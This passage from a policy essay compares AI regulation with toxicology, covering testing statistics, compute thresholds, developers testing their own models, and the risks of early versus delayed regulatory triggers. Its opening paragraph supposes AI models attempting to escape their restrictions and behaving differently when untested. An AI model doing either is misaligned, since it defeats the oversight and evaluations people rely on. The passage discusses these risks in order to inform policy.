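The trial depends on a danger that humans can rehearse safely, and losing control of an AI system is much harder to rehearse. If evaluators gave a model 3,000 tasks and saw no attempts to escape its restrictions, they could be 95% confident that the rate of attempts was below about 1 in 1,000 (roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks). A model that does a million tasks a day could still try to escape about a thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting on loss of control and on whether people can still monitor the newest models.

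Toxicologists can give rats a high dose of a chemical and use the results to estimate the risk at the lower doses people receive. AI has no comparable dose-response curve. Doubling a model's computing power does not double its danger, and a dangerous ability may appear without much warning. Researchers can test a model under extreme conditions, for instance by removing its safeguards, but they have no established way to calculate the risk in ordinary use from the results.

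AI also changes much faster than chemicals. A two-year rat study is useful because the chemical will be the same when the study ends, but a developer may have replaced its model several times by then. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years and would no longer trigger the EU's presumption. Meanwhile, the threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as companies bought more computers.

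AI developers run most of the tests themselves. REACH has a similar weakness, since chemical companies supply their own studies, but toxicologists at least share long-established methods that others can check. The UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists a question for the companies about whether they should decide for themselves if a model is powerful enough to need independent testing. The companies have an interest in the answer, as does any organisation that sells evaluations.

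Finally, when regulators acted on smoking, asbestos and benzene, they had evidence from people who had already died. An AI catastrophe would have no precedent, so past data cannot show that a test for it works. But AI is easier to study in one way, because evaluators can run thousands of experiments on identical copies of a model, which toxicologists cannot do with people or rats.

### Whether early triggers entrench mistakes

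These differences support an argument for waiting. A threshold that a legislature picks too early may stay in force long after people have stopped believing in it. Companies arrange their products around it, regulators hire people to administer it, and the public may assume that everything below it is safe. EPA, for example, still uses its somewhat arbitrary tenfold uncertainty factors. The California Report also warns that early choices about a technology can shape policy for a long time, although it concludes that policymakers should assess risks early.

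Delay can entrench mistakes too. The 1976 chemicals law and the 2009 tobacco law both exempted products already on sale, giving those products lasting advantages over newer, possibly safer ones. If AI developers release the weights of a dangerous model before any rule applies, nobody can recall the copies.

Legislators can reduce the danger of an early mistake by making the trigger easy to revise, but that also makes it easier to manipulate. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, so it can respond quickly to technical progress but also to lobbying. California's threshold is better protected from a governor who opposes it, but it may become obsolete before legislators agree to change it. A sensible compromise would let an agency change the threshold only after publishing its reasons and consulting the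 public, with the old threshold in force until the new one takes effect.

An early mistake does little harm if the trigger only requires reports, but if a default like the one for hazardous models is mistaken, it could keep a useful medical tool from thousands of doctors and researchers. That default should expire after perhaps three years unless the legislature renews it, and the regulator should have to publish how many models it restricted and how many of those later proved harmless.
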